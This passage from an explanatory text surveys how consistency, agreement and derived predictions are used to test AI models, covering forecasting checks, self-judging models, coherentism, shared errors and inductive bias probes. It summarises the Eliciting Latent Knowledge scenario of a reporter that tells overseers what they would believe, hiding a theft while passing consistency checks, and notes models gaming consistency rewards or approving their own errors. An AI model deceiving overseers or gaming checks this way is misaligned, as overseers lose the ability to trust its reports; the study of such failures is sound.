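The researchers needed questions with known outcomes that the models could not have seen in training. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all settled in mid-2024. GPT-4o combined the questions into sets for the ten checks, and a further step removed sets with faulty logic. The researchers then put each question separately to forecasters built on eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some forecasters were told to reason before answering, and most answered 5,000 sets.

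The team compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its forecasts and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlations, with the single checks sorted by the first column. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

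| Check | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist | Market questions, arbitrage | Market questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double conditional | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Conditional | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| But | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| And | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Consequence | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
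| And-or | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Expected evidence | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Or | −0.24 | −0.31 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Negation | −0.36 | −0.13 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| All ten together | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Taken together, the checks correlate with accuracy in every column, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85. The conditional check has the highest correlation, 0.92 on market questions. Negation, the simplest check, correlates negatively with accuracy on news questions.

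A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, though its answers are uninformative. It fails only "but", where 50% would have to equal 50% plus 50%, and the two conditional checks, where 50% of 50% would have to equal 50%. On news questions, the only checks with correlations above 0.5 are these three and "and". Checks that a forecaster can pass by hedging probably carry less information about accuracy, which would help to explain the pattern.

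These figures come from few forecasters, several of which share the same underlying model. The 0.49 correlation is based on only 12 forecasters, and one that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if consistency and accuracy were unrelated. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 results for single checks, so it is probably partly due to luck.

Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Paleka and colleagues measured how well errors on a general knowledge test predicted the Brier scores, and found correlations of 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The ten checks together had higher correlations on both sets, though not much higher when scored by arbitrage. The researchers also cite earlier work that found little or no link between answering paraphrases consistently and answering correctly on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

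The models were far from consistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on more than half of the sets. The link between consistency and accuracy could be stronger or weaker in current systems, which forecast much better. The team also published 3,000 checks on events to be settled by 2028.

### Making a forecaster consistent

The trader's calculation produces a profit and also a consistent set of prices. Paleka and colleagues tested whether these prices make better forecasts than the originals, using a system they called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the system generates the related questions for one of the checks, asks a language model for all the forecasts, calculates the consistent prices and returns the one for the original question.

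One round of combining answers does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system answers the first question by combining 50% with 60%, which gives about 55%, and the second by combining 60% with 70%, which gives about 65%, so the two answers still differ by 10 points. Feeding the system's output back through it helps, and the researchers proved that the inconsistency vanishes if the repeated answers converge to values between 0 and 1. But they estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question even on the cheap GPT-4o-mini, so they tried only a few versions.

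The table shows results on news questions for GPT-4o-mini alone and after four rounds of correction. All rows except the last give the average guaranteed profit. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation check | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
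| Expected evidence check | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Conditional check | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the checks it corrected for. Correcting for negation nearly eliminated violations of that check, but it doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for paraphrase or expected evidence made the forecasts slightly more accurate, and the expected evidence version improved on all ten checks. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the corrections did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. That is a fair summary of the results overall, but it understates how well the expected evidence version did.

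Correction can make a forecast worse. Suppose a model forecasts well but handles negated questions badly, answering 50% to all of them. If it gives 90% to an event that then happens, correction for negation lowers the forecast to 75%. The two answers are now consistent, but the calculation has given the uninformative 50% as much weight as the good forecast.

The same thing happens to the cold-snap forecasts. The model's original forecasts of 30%, 80% and 24% satisfied the conditional check. Correcting each one separately against a negated answer of 50% changes them to about 40%, 67% and 36%. These no longer satisfy the check, because 40% of 67% is about 27%, not 36%.

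Correction for expected evidence works differently, since it makes the model estimate the same probability again using a second event that might affect the first. Averaging two estimates often helps if their errors differ. Paleka and colleagues did not compare this correction with asking the model to think about the second event before answering, so the arbitrage calculation may have added nothing.

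Developers could also reward a model for consistency during training, but it might then learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, for instance by drifting towards 50%. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose checks that the model is likely to do badly on.

### A model as judge of its own answers

Many systems now have a language model write something and then review its own work. The review is hard to interpret if the model applies different standards when writing and reviewing. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models for this inconsistency, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, a model was asked to produce something with a certain property, then judged in a separate request whether its output had that property. Here too, the second question contains the model's answer to the first.

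The 12 kinds of test covered 491 concepts from general, medical and financial questions. In one, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answered the rewritten question. Mancoridis and Hitzig scaled the results so that 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On this test Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. In another test, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line in a football stadium as an example of a concept and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked. When it reviewed this output, it answered that the line did not have all of them. Repeating 200 of the tests five times gave the same judgement about 92% of the time, so random variation accounts for little of the disagreement.

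High agreement between a model's answers may not be a good reason to choose it over another model. Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that AI answers contained real mistakes, and measured how often each model repeated them. Models with higher agreement repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a medical exam. They estimate that a model with perfect agreement has roughly three times the odds of repeating a mistake as one with chance-level agreement.

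The comparison is based on differences between only ten models. Within any one model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it.

Part of the explanation may be that some models approve of whatever they see. Such a model would agree with its own earlier output and overlook its own errors. This fits the test that contributed most to the result, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then reviews it. In the medical cases about triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), models' answers were often broadly right but left out safety warnings or the signs that should send someone to hospital. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated a habit of approval from real consistency. A tester could separate them by mixing in outputs that lack the required property, which a consistent model should reject.

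## When consistency and agreement are evidence of truth

A set of answers can be consistent even if every answer is false, although a contradiction always means that at least one is wrong. Suppose the tomato grower has four varieties and asks the sealed program, for every pair, which variety will yield more next week. There are six pairs, so there are 64 possible sets of answers. In 40 of them, some answers form a circle (A above B, B above C, C above A), so at least one is wrong. The other 24 are consistent, and each amounts to a ranking of the four varieties. Only one ranking is right, and its reverse gets every pair wrong.

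Passing the check can still make it more likely that the answers are right. A fully correct set of answers is always consistent, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{all correct} \mid \text{consistent}) = \frac{P(\text{all correct})}{P(\text{consistent})}$$

If the program tossed a coin for each pair, its answers would all be correct one time in 64 and consistent 24 times in 64. Finding them consistent would raise the probability that they are all correct from 1/64 to 1/24. The size of the increase depends on how likely the program was to give inconsistent answers. A program that first puts the varieties in a list and then reads its answers off the list can't be inconsistent, so finding its answers consistent doesn't change the probability that they are correct. If a system adjusts its answers until they fit together, as ArbitrageForecaster tries to do, their consistency is weaker evidence of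 truth the better the adjustment works.

The 23 wrong rankings illustrate an old objection to coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that any coherent system of beliefs may have equally coherent rivals that are incompatible with it. Most leading coherentists respond by giving beliefs close to experience a special role, which is the role that anchors have for a learned model.

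### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described how agreement could establish a claim that no single source makes credible. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness could tell any of very many stories, so unless the witnesses are telling the truth, "this agreement is highly unlikely".

A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose two programs each forecast which of ten bands the harvest will fall in, and all ten are equally likely beforehand. Each program is right 60% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong bands. If the programs err independently, both are right 36% of the time. Both are wrong 16% of the time, but they then name the same band only once in nine cases. So when they agree, the probability that they are right is

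$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2/9} \approx 0.95$$

If the second program copies the first, they always agree, and their shared answer is right 60% of the time. Even a little copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. If the second program copies the first on one question in ten and works independently on the rest, a shared answer is right 87% of the time.

Lewis thought that each witness needs some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist, argued in 1985 that independent witnesses with none could still make a story credible by agreeing on it. The philosopher Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, if "independent" has its usual meaning in probability theory. Let $A$ be a claim and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports that it is true. If neither report alone changes the probability of $A$, so that $P(A \mid E_1) = P(A \mid E_2) = P(A)$, then each report is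 equally likely whether $A$ is true or false. For independent witnesses, the probability of both reports is the product of the two separate probabilities, so it is also the same whether $A$ is true or false, and $P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = P(A)$.

In the harvest example, a program that guesses at random is right 10% of the time, and when two such programs agree, they are still right 10% of the time. But agreement is evidence of truth when the programs are even slightly better than chance. If each program is right 20% of the time, two that agree are right 36% of the time, and five that agree are right 86% of the time.

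Some philosophers reject the proof's assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the argument against BonJour in 1997, later decided that other definitions of independence and lack of credibility fit the ordinary ideas better. But the proof's definitions are still standard, and they suit a tester well. They imply that agreement between models cannot entirely replace checked answers, because someone has to establish that each model does better than chance on questions of this kind.

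### Why the more coherent story may be less likely

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that testers cannot score sets of answers by how well they hang together and trust the set with the higher score. In a simpler example than theirs, one source reports that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly. A third source then reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains the first two claims and makes the whole set more coherent. But all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone, because the third could be false even if the first two are true.

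Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the evidence. It should compare how probable each set of claims is given that the sources reported them, and the larger set comes with an extra report. They gave an example in which the larger, more coherent set is also more probable given the reports.

Later results further weakened the case for treating coherence as evidence of truth. In 2003 Bovens and Stephan Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims and showed that the first is more probable than the second if the witnesses are less reliable, but less probable if they are more reliable. A measure of coherence that depends only on the claims ranks the two sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Olsson proved in 2005 that a similar problem arises even when just two witnesses report the same thing. Both results assume that the witnesses are independent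 and individually credible, the conditions most favourable to coherence.

The harvest forecasts show how this can happen. Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring coherence by dividing the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. When two sources make the same claim, the score is one divided by the claim's initial probability, so a claim that starts at 10% scores 10 and one that starts at 50% scores 2. If the sources choose among equally likely bands and are right 60% of the time, a band they agree on is 95% likely to be right when there are ten bands and 69% likely when there are two. The higher score then goes with the higher probability. But suppose each source instead says yes or no to a single claim, saying yes 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. After two yeses, a claim that started at 10% has a probability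 of 20%, and one that started at 50% has a probability of 69%. The scores are still 10 and 2, so the claim with the higher score is now the less probable one.

These theorems show that no measure of coherence is always right, but one could still be right most of the time. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually goes with higher probability. But to judge how strongly a particular agreement supports a claim, a tester needs to know how often the sources err and how their errors are related.

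### One model asked many times

Asking a model one question in several wordings is more like hearing one witness repeat a story than hearing several witnesses. The answers all come from the same weights, so they can all share a misconception. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how often this happens in finance, where professional exams supply reliable answer keys.

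They took 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets contained multiple-choice questions from exams for financial and market analysts, and the fourth, FinQA, contained questions that required calculations from financial tables. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, paraphrasing, adding irrelevant details or translating it into another language, and made three versions for each kind of alteration. They put the questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one question and one kind of alteration, each observation records the consistency of a model's answers across the original and the three altered versions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the model's answer was correct. The table divides the 23,170 observations at a consistency of 0.8.

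| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Consistency is clearly informative, because the odds of an error were about eight times higher when it was low. Keeping only the consistent answers would retain 90% of the observations and cut the error rate by a third, but 60% of all the errors would remain.

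Both facts follow from the models being consistent on 93% of the observations they got right and 60% of those they got wrong. As in logic, inconsistency is therefore much stronger evidence of error than consistency is of correctness. A consistent answer multiplies the odds of being correct by only about 1.5, while an inconsistent one divides them by more than 5.

Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7% of the high-consistency errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. They take this as evidence of stable wrong preferences that further sampling cannot remove, but the percentage seems to reflect the mix of question types. Their formula scores four multiple-choice answers at 1 if they are all the same and 0.59 if one differs, so four answers that score at least 0.8 must be identical. The three multiple-choice question sets supplied 942 of the 1,213 high-consistency errors,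 which is also 77.7%. The formula also explains much of why the share of consistent errors barely changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1.

The two models also tended to fail together. On the 4,264 items that both had answered, they shared 159 high-consistency errors, 3.54 times the 45 that the researchers would expect if the models erred independently. If that baseline covers errors of every kind, as it appears to, the ratio is too low, because both models were wrong on 282 items in all. Some of the excess would arise even without a common misconception, because some questions are harder than others. The 23,170 observations also come from only 800 questions, all about finance, so they carry less weight than the same number of separate questions would.

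Sampling one model repeatedly on the same question has similar limits. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from the GPT-4.1 family by asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct, but the correlation ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 repeated itself more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but was no more accurate. When at least 80% of the full model's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

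The gap can be even wider on a simple visual task. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, through their ordinary chat apps, on reading the direction of each letter E on eye charts with 61 Es. On four of the charts all the Es pointed the same way, so a consistent reader should give the same direction 61 times. Gemini's fast mode did so in 96% of trials, but its overall accuracy was 43.0%. It read the chart of right-facing Es well, but its most common wrong answer was "right", and it got only 11% of the left-facing Es, 1% of the downward ones and none of the upward ones correct.

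GPT's fast mode was 100% consistent and 97.0% accurate. Claude's was also 100% consistent, but only 76.3% accurate, because it misread every E on the upward chart, mostly as pointing down. The consistency check could not distinguish these models because a model can pass it by repeating one direction. A program that answered "right" to everything would be 100% consistent but 25% accurate on the four uniform charts.

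### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Agreement between copies of a model can come from shared mistakes, but disagreement between them may still show how many mistakes they make. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that, under one condition, disagreement gives the exact error rate without any labels.

Suppose a developer trains the same network many times, varying only random elements such as the starting weights. The trained copies form an ensemble, and the share of copies that give a particular answer is the ensemble's confidence in it. The ensemble is calibrated if answers given by 80% of the copies are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other share. The theorem is that if the ensemble is calibrated, two randomly chosen copies disagree, on average, as often as a single copy is wrong.

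The proof is short when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the networks classify tomato plants as diseased or healthy, and consider all the plants that a share $q$ of the copies call diseased. Two random copies disagree about such a plant if one answers "diseased" and the other "healthy", which has probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

By calibration, a share $q$ of these plants are diseased, and a random copy is wrong about each of them with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ are healthy, and a random copy is wrong about each of them with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore also $2q(1-q)$. For $q = 0.8$, both rates are 32%. The rates match for every $q$, so they match across all the plants.

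In real networks, the rate of disagreement came close to the error rate. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of a network on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Copies that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of new photos and were wrong on 33.7%. When the training photos differed as well, the copies disagreed on 34.8% and were wrong on 33.6%. Such a close match was not guaranteed, because two networks that are each wrong on a third of the photos could disagree on anywhere from none to two thirds of them.

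Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. They show that the disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own confidence, so the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration. Checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for those data, and a tester who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a caveat that, according to Kirsch and Gal, they added after reading a draft of the criticism.

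Calibration also tends to fail when testers need it most. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new photos from the same collection and on CINIC-10, which adds photos from another source. On both test sets, calibration worsened as disagreement increased, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Yet the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the theorem does not explain. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that disagreement stayed close to the error rate under some distribution shifts but not others, such as when networks trained on photos had to classify sketches.

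Rising disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but low disagreement doesn't justify confidence. If every copy of the greenhouse model has learned from summer records that more heat means more tomatoes, they will all make similar wrong predictions for December.

### Errors that language models share

Models from different companies may be more independent than copies of one network, which have the same design and often the same training data, but their errors can still be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

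In the harvest example, when both programs were wrong, they named the same band one time in nine. If they had done so 60% of the time, an answer they agreed on would have a 79% chance of being right instead of 95%, even if each program got questions wrong independently of the other.

Models from the same company shared more errors in both sets of leaderboard data. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Part of the trend may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two accurate models will probably both give the correct answer to a question whose official answer is wrong, and this will be counted as a shared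 error. Still, the worry remains that the most capable models, whose agreement people would most like to use as evidence, are not very independent.

Shared errors also distort the marks that models give one another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

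Majority votes have had mixed success. In the eye-chart study, Wasif and colleagues compared each model and mode with the majority answer across all of them. Each matched the majority about as often as it was right. Gemini's fast mode matched the majority on 44.2% of the letters and was right on 43.0%. The two rates were close because the majority was right on most charts and because each model's own answers counted towards the majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

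Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two things that determine how often a pair of models will accept the same false claim. If one model accepts a share $p_1$ of false claims, the other accepts a share $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then both accept a share

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

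If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If the first model also makes every error the second makes, both will accept 5%, ten times as many. Lower correlation therefore helps, but so does greater accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using small probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

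Consistency checks can expose some of these shared errors without labels. If two models both accept that 17 is a prime number and also that it is not, they share an error, because one of those claims must be false. Counting such cases gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared error. The true rate can be much higher, because the count misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but counting contradictions guaranteed a minimum of only 2% to 11%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better minimum is possible without labels or further assumptions. When both models accept one claim and reject its opposite, a tester without labels would observe the same answers whichever claim were true.

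### A system that simulates its judge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, uses a similar idea. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and train part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening there. They reward the reporter when its answers match their own in cases they believe they understand.

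At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One reports what the system has learned about the vault. The other predicts what a human judge would believe after seeing the camera footage, and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers as long as the judge is right. Their answers differ if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, because the second reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

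Consistency checks may not distinguish a reporter that simulates a human judge from a truthful one. A judge who has seen the picture believes that the diamond is in its place, that nobody has taken it and that the vault does not need a replacement. These beliefs are consistent with each other, so a reporter that simulates the judge will pass every check that the judge's own beliefs would pass. The argument resembles the theorem that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the consistency condition of contrast-consistent search. The simulated judge is more worrying in one respect, because training on human judgements directly rewards a system for predicting them, whereas a system is unlikely to learn an arbitrary feature such as whether a question has an even number of letters.

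Enough consistency checks should expose a reporter that simply simulates a human judge. People give different answers to differently worded questions and misjudge probabilities, and a faithful simulation would make the same mistakes. But if developers also reward consistency, the reporter could learn to simulate a more careful judge, or to remove inconsistencies from the simulated answers before giving them. Its answers would then be more coherent but still false.

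A more promising reply is to vary what the judge can see. Which camera the judge watches can change the judge's beliefs, but not whether the diamond is in the vault. If the reporter's answer changes when the testers tell it that the judge will see only the left-hand camera, the answer probably tracks the judge's beliefs. This test works only if the reporter adjusts its simulation to the judge described. A reporter that always simulated a judge with access to every camera would give the same answer each time and pass.

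Others may hope that a capable system contains only a few features that behave like truth across a wide range of questions. If those features represent the truth and the opinions of a few kinds of people, a few well-chosen labels might distinguish them. The experiments with Alice's opinions offer some support for this, since probes trained with correct labels did well there.

The argument also shows only that a simulator could pass, not that training would produce one. The report deliberately looks for cases in which a training method might fail, and does not estimate how common they would be. Training might favour the honest reporter if simulating a person takes more computation than reporting what the system already represents. But simulation could take less computation if the system represents the vault so differently from people that translating its representation into human terms is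 harder than predicting what people will think.

Testers can tell the two reporters apart only in cases where the judge is wrong and someone else knows the truth. They could stage a theft by hiring someone to remove the diamond and cover the camera, and then ask the reporter where the diamond is. A reporter that simulates a person watching the camera would fail. But a reporter that simulates the testers would pass, because the testers know about the staged theft, and it would still be wrong about any theft that fooled them.

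## Testing the predictions that follow from a model

A model's answers may agree with one another and still share a mistake, so testing the model also requires comparing it with the world. If the comparison uses cases like those in the training data, a good result may show only that the model has learned those cases. A derived prediction follows from what the model has learned but was not its training target. It is a harder test, provided nobody used the answer to adjust or choose the model.

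The tomato grower's greenhouse model makes such a prediction about a boiler breakdown. Comparing it with a simpler model shows how useful this forecast is. The simpler model leaves out $Z$ and ties each harvest to the same week's heating, so that $Y_t = 40 + 3H_t$. If the heating hardly varied over the summer, both models fit the records about equally well. The table shows the harvests, in kilograms, that each model predicts if the heating instead fails for one week after a long spell at 10 kilowatts.

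| | Breakdown week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with $Z$ | 55 | 62.5 | 66.25 | 30 |
| Model without $Z$ | 40 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

A single breakdown can therefore distinguish two models that a whole summer of records could not, if the grower looks at the weekly harvests and not just the total.

### Novel predictions and severe tests

Philosophers call a theory's correct prediction novel if the theory wasn't built to fit it. A famous example comes from Fresnel's wave theory of light, which he entered in a competition in 1818. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot. Fresnel wrongly believed that light waves travel through an ether, so the successful prediction supported the relations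 in his theory more than that belief.

A prediction can test a model even if the predicted fact is already known. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity gives the correct rate. John Worrall, among others, argues that an old fact can support a theory just as a new one can, as long as nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. For a learned model, the equivalent requirement is that the answer was not in the training data, which is hard to establish for a language model trained on much of the internet.

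The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a more general account of why some successes count for more than others. She holds that a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false:

$$\text{severity} = P(\text{a worse fit than the one observed, if the claim is false})$$

Fitting the training data well is a weak test of a model, because training adjusts the model until it fits, whether or not its relations are right.

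Suppose harvests vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.5 kilograms, and the model with $Z$ passes if a harvest comes within 5 kilograms of its forecast. In the breakdown week, a greenhouse that worked without $Z$ would produce such a harvest less than once in 10,000 times. One week later it would do so about 16% of the time, so a test that week is less severe. Measuring only the total loss would not test whether $Z$ belongs in the model.

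The main objection to relying on derived predictions is that a lucky or overly flexible model may pass too. If developers test 1,000 models that guess at random on five yes-or-no predictions each, about 31 will get all five right. The greenhouse model could match almost any recovery if it had a setting for plant hardiness that the grower filled in after the breakdown.

Mayo answers that neither success came from a severe test, since a false model would probably have succeeded too. This seems right, but it is difficult to estimate how probable a false success was. The tester has to know how many models the developers tried, how freely each could adapt, and which rivals are worth excluding. The breakdown counts against the model without $Z$, but not against one in which plants recover from one cold week and die after three. Writing down the prediction and the pass mark in advance, and not changing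 the model afterwards, removes some of the difficulty.

### The inductive bias probe

Foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, allow a different kind of derived prediction. If such a model has learned how some part of the world works, it should use that knowledge when it learns a new task from a few examples. A few examples always fit many possible answers, and a learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some of those answers over others. Vafa and colleagues built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

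In one of their cases, a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and can move left, move right or stay put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at the second position, so they lead to the same state. The researchers first trained networks to predict the walker's next move. They then labelled each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned a network, which means training it a little further, on a small set of walks paired with the labels of the positions reached. Finally, they had the network label other walks. They repeated this with many random labellings, starting from the original network each time.

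Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label the network gives $x$ after fine-tuning on the dataset $D$. The probe has two scores:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is the probability that the network gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state. D-IB is the probability that it gives different labels to two sequences that lead to different states. Both are calculated over random pairs of sequences and random datasets. A network that labels everything 0 gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so a tester needs both measures.

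Even a perfect learner would score only 0.5 under the D-IB formula here, because two positions receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues report scores on a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for perfect performance.

The design partly answers the objection about luck and flexibility. A flexible network can fit any small dataset, but it is scored on sequences outside that dataset, and a lucky guess about one labelling will not help with the next.

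On the five-position line, the move each network rated most likely was always legal. Yet a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, scored only 0.48 on respecting state and 0.68 on distinguishing states. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 after training on 20 million games. The same network scored 0.71 and 0.84 without that training, so learning to predict moves had not given it a bias towards the board.

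The networks seem to have grouped together boards that allow the same next moves. Similarly, a taxi network can produce legal turns without tracking the exact corner. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Networks with better probe scores also did better at new tasks that depend on the board, such as predicting which player has more tiles.

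A low score shows only that a network does not generalise by the states the tester had in mind. It doesn't show which states the network uses instead. The probe also requires knowing in advance which situations really are the same.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

In the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts planets' orbits had also learned a law of force that explains them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to much else.

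Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer separately on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of that state. After fine-tuning, it often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in very similar states.

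They also fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. The team then ran a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers, and applied it to the transformer's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, one of them $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three of the five did not involve distance at all. For a comparison model that received the true state as its input, the same search found Newton's law every time.

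The program returns a formula for any numbers it receives, so the strange laws describe the transformer's bad predictions and probably aren't laws it used to make them. The transformer's excellent training on orbits helped it very little with forces, which is more telling.

However, the simulation that produced the training data left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet kept to an ellipse. A network could therefore predict a planet's path by continuing the curve, without any knowledge of force.

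### Three changes that led to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked what had stopped the transformer from learning about forces, and changed three parts of the design.

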